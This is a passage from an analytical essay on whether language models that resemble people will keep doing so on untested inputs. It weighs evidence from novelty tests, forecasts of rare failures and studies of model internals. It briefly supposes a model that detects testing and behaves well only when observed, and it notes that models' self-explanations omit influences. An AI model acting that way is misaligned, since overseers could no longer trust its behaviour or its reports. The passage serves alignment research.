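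Harding's objection is weaker when one check can cover many uses. Manning and Horton tested people on 1,500 games and learned something about 883,320. Simulations can also help researchers decide what to ask people, as Bafna and colleagues recommend. A poor ranking of draft questions wastes some space in a survey but doesn't replace anyone's answers. With either approach, the department would still need to ask people about the new vaccine, unless it had already asked them a sample of questions from a family that included vaccines like this one.

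### Evidence that reaches further

Nobody can test a model on every input, but evidence about how its similarity to people changes, when that similarity fails, and how the model works could help predict whether it would behave like people on untested inputs. Each kind of evidence would affect the three positions differently.

One useful finding would be that a model's likeness to people declines smoothly as inputs become less familiar. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues took a step toward measuring this in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, where they tested models at several levels of novelty, up to completely unseen studies. A slow, predictable decline through every level would favor the optimists who think that training on human text produces humanlike generalization. A sudden collapse at some level, especially one where people still agreed with each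 other, would favor Yudkowsky's side. Neither result would affect Carlsmith's position much, because a model can become less humanlike and remain safe. A smooth decline across new wordings and subjects also wouldn't show what happens when the model gains a new power.

Successful forecasts of failures could support any of the three positions, depending on how people made them. If researchers using the persona selection model repeatedly and correctly predicted which odd behaviors a new kind of training would cause, that would support the optimists. Yudkowsky's side would gain support by correctly predicting specific failures that people wouldn't share, which would also answer the complaint that its theory makes no testable predictions about current systems.

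Forecasts that work without comparing models to people would support Carlsmith's position. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a bad answer, then extrapolated from the riskiest ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the correct value. Developers could use this method even on a model with thoroughly alien motives. But it assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, so it can reveal rarer failures of a familiar kind and may miss those that appear only in a new situation.

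Knowledge of a model's internal mechanisms could help predict its behavior in situations that developers can't safely create. Suppose researchers found that the same internal process stopped a model from deceiving people in every test, and could show that it would still work if the model had a real chance at power. This would mainly support Carlsmith, since the process wouldn't need to be humanlike. If they found that the model checked whether it was being tested and behaved well only when it was, this would strongly support Yudkowsky's side.

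Supporting the optimists this way would be harder, because researchers would also need to know what happens inside people. Hullman and colleagues note that researchers can inspect a model's internal activity but can't check a person's explanation of a choice in the same way, and that people are often wrong about their own reasons. Models' explanations are unreliable too, and sometimes leave out things that affected their answers. Hullman and colleagues suggest using a model's internal features to form hypotheses about what people respond to, then testing those hypotheses on people. If changing the feature that affected the model's answers changed people's answers in the same way, on both new and old items, the optimists would have better evidence than matching answers alone.
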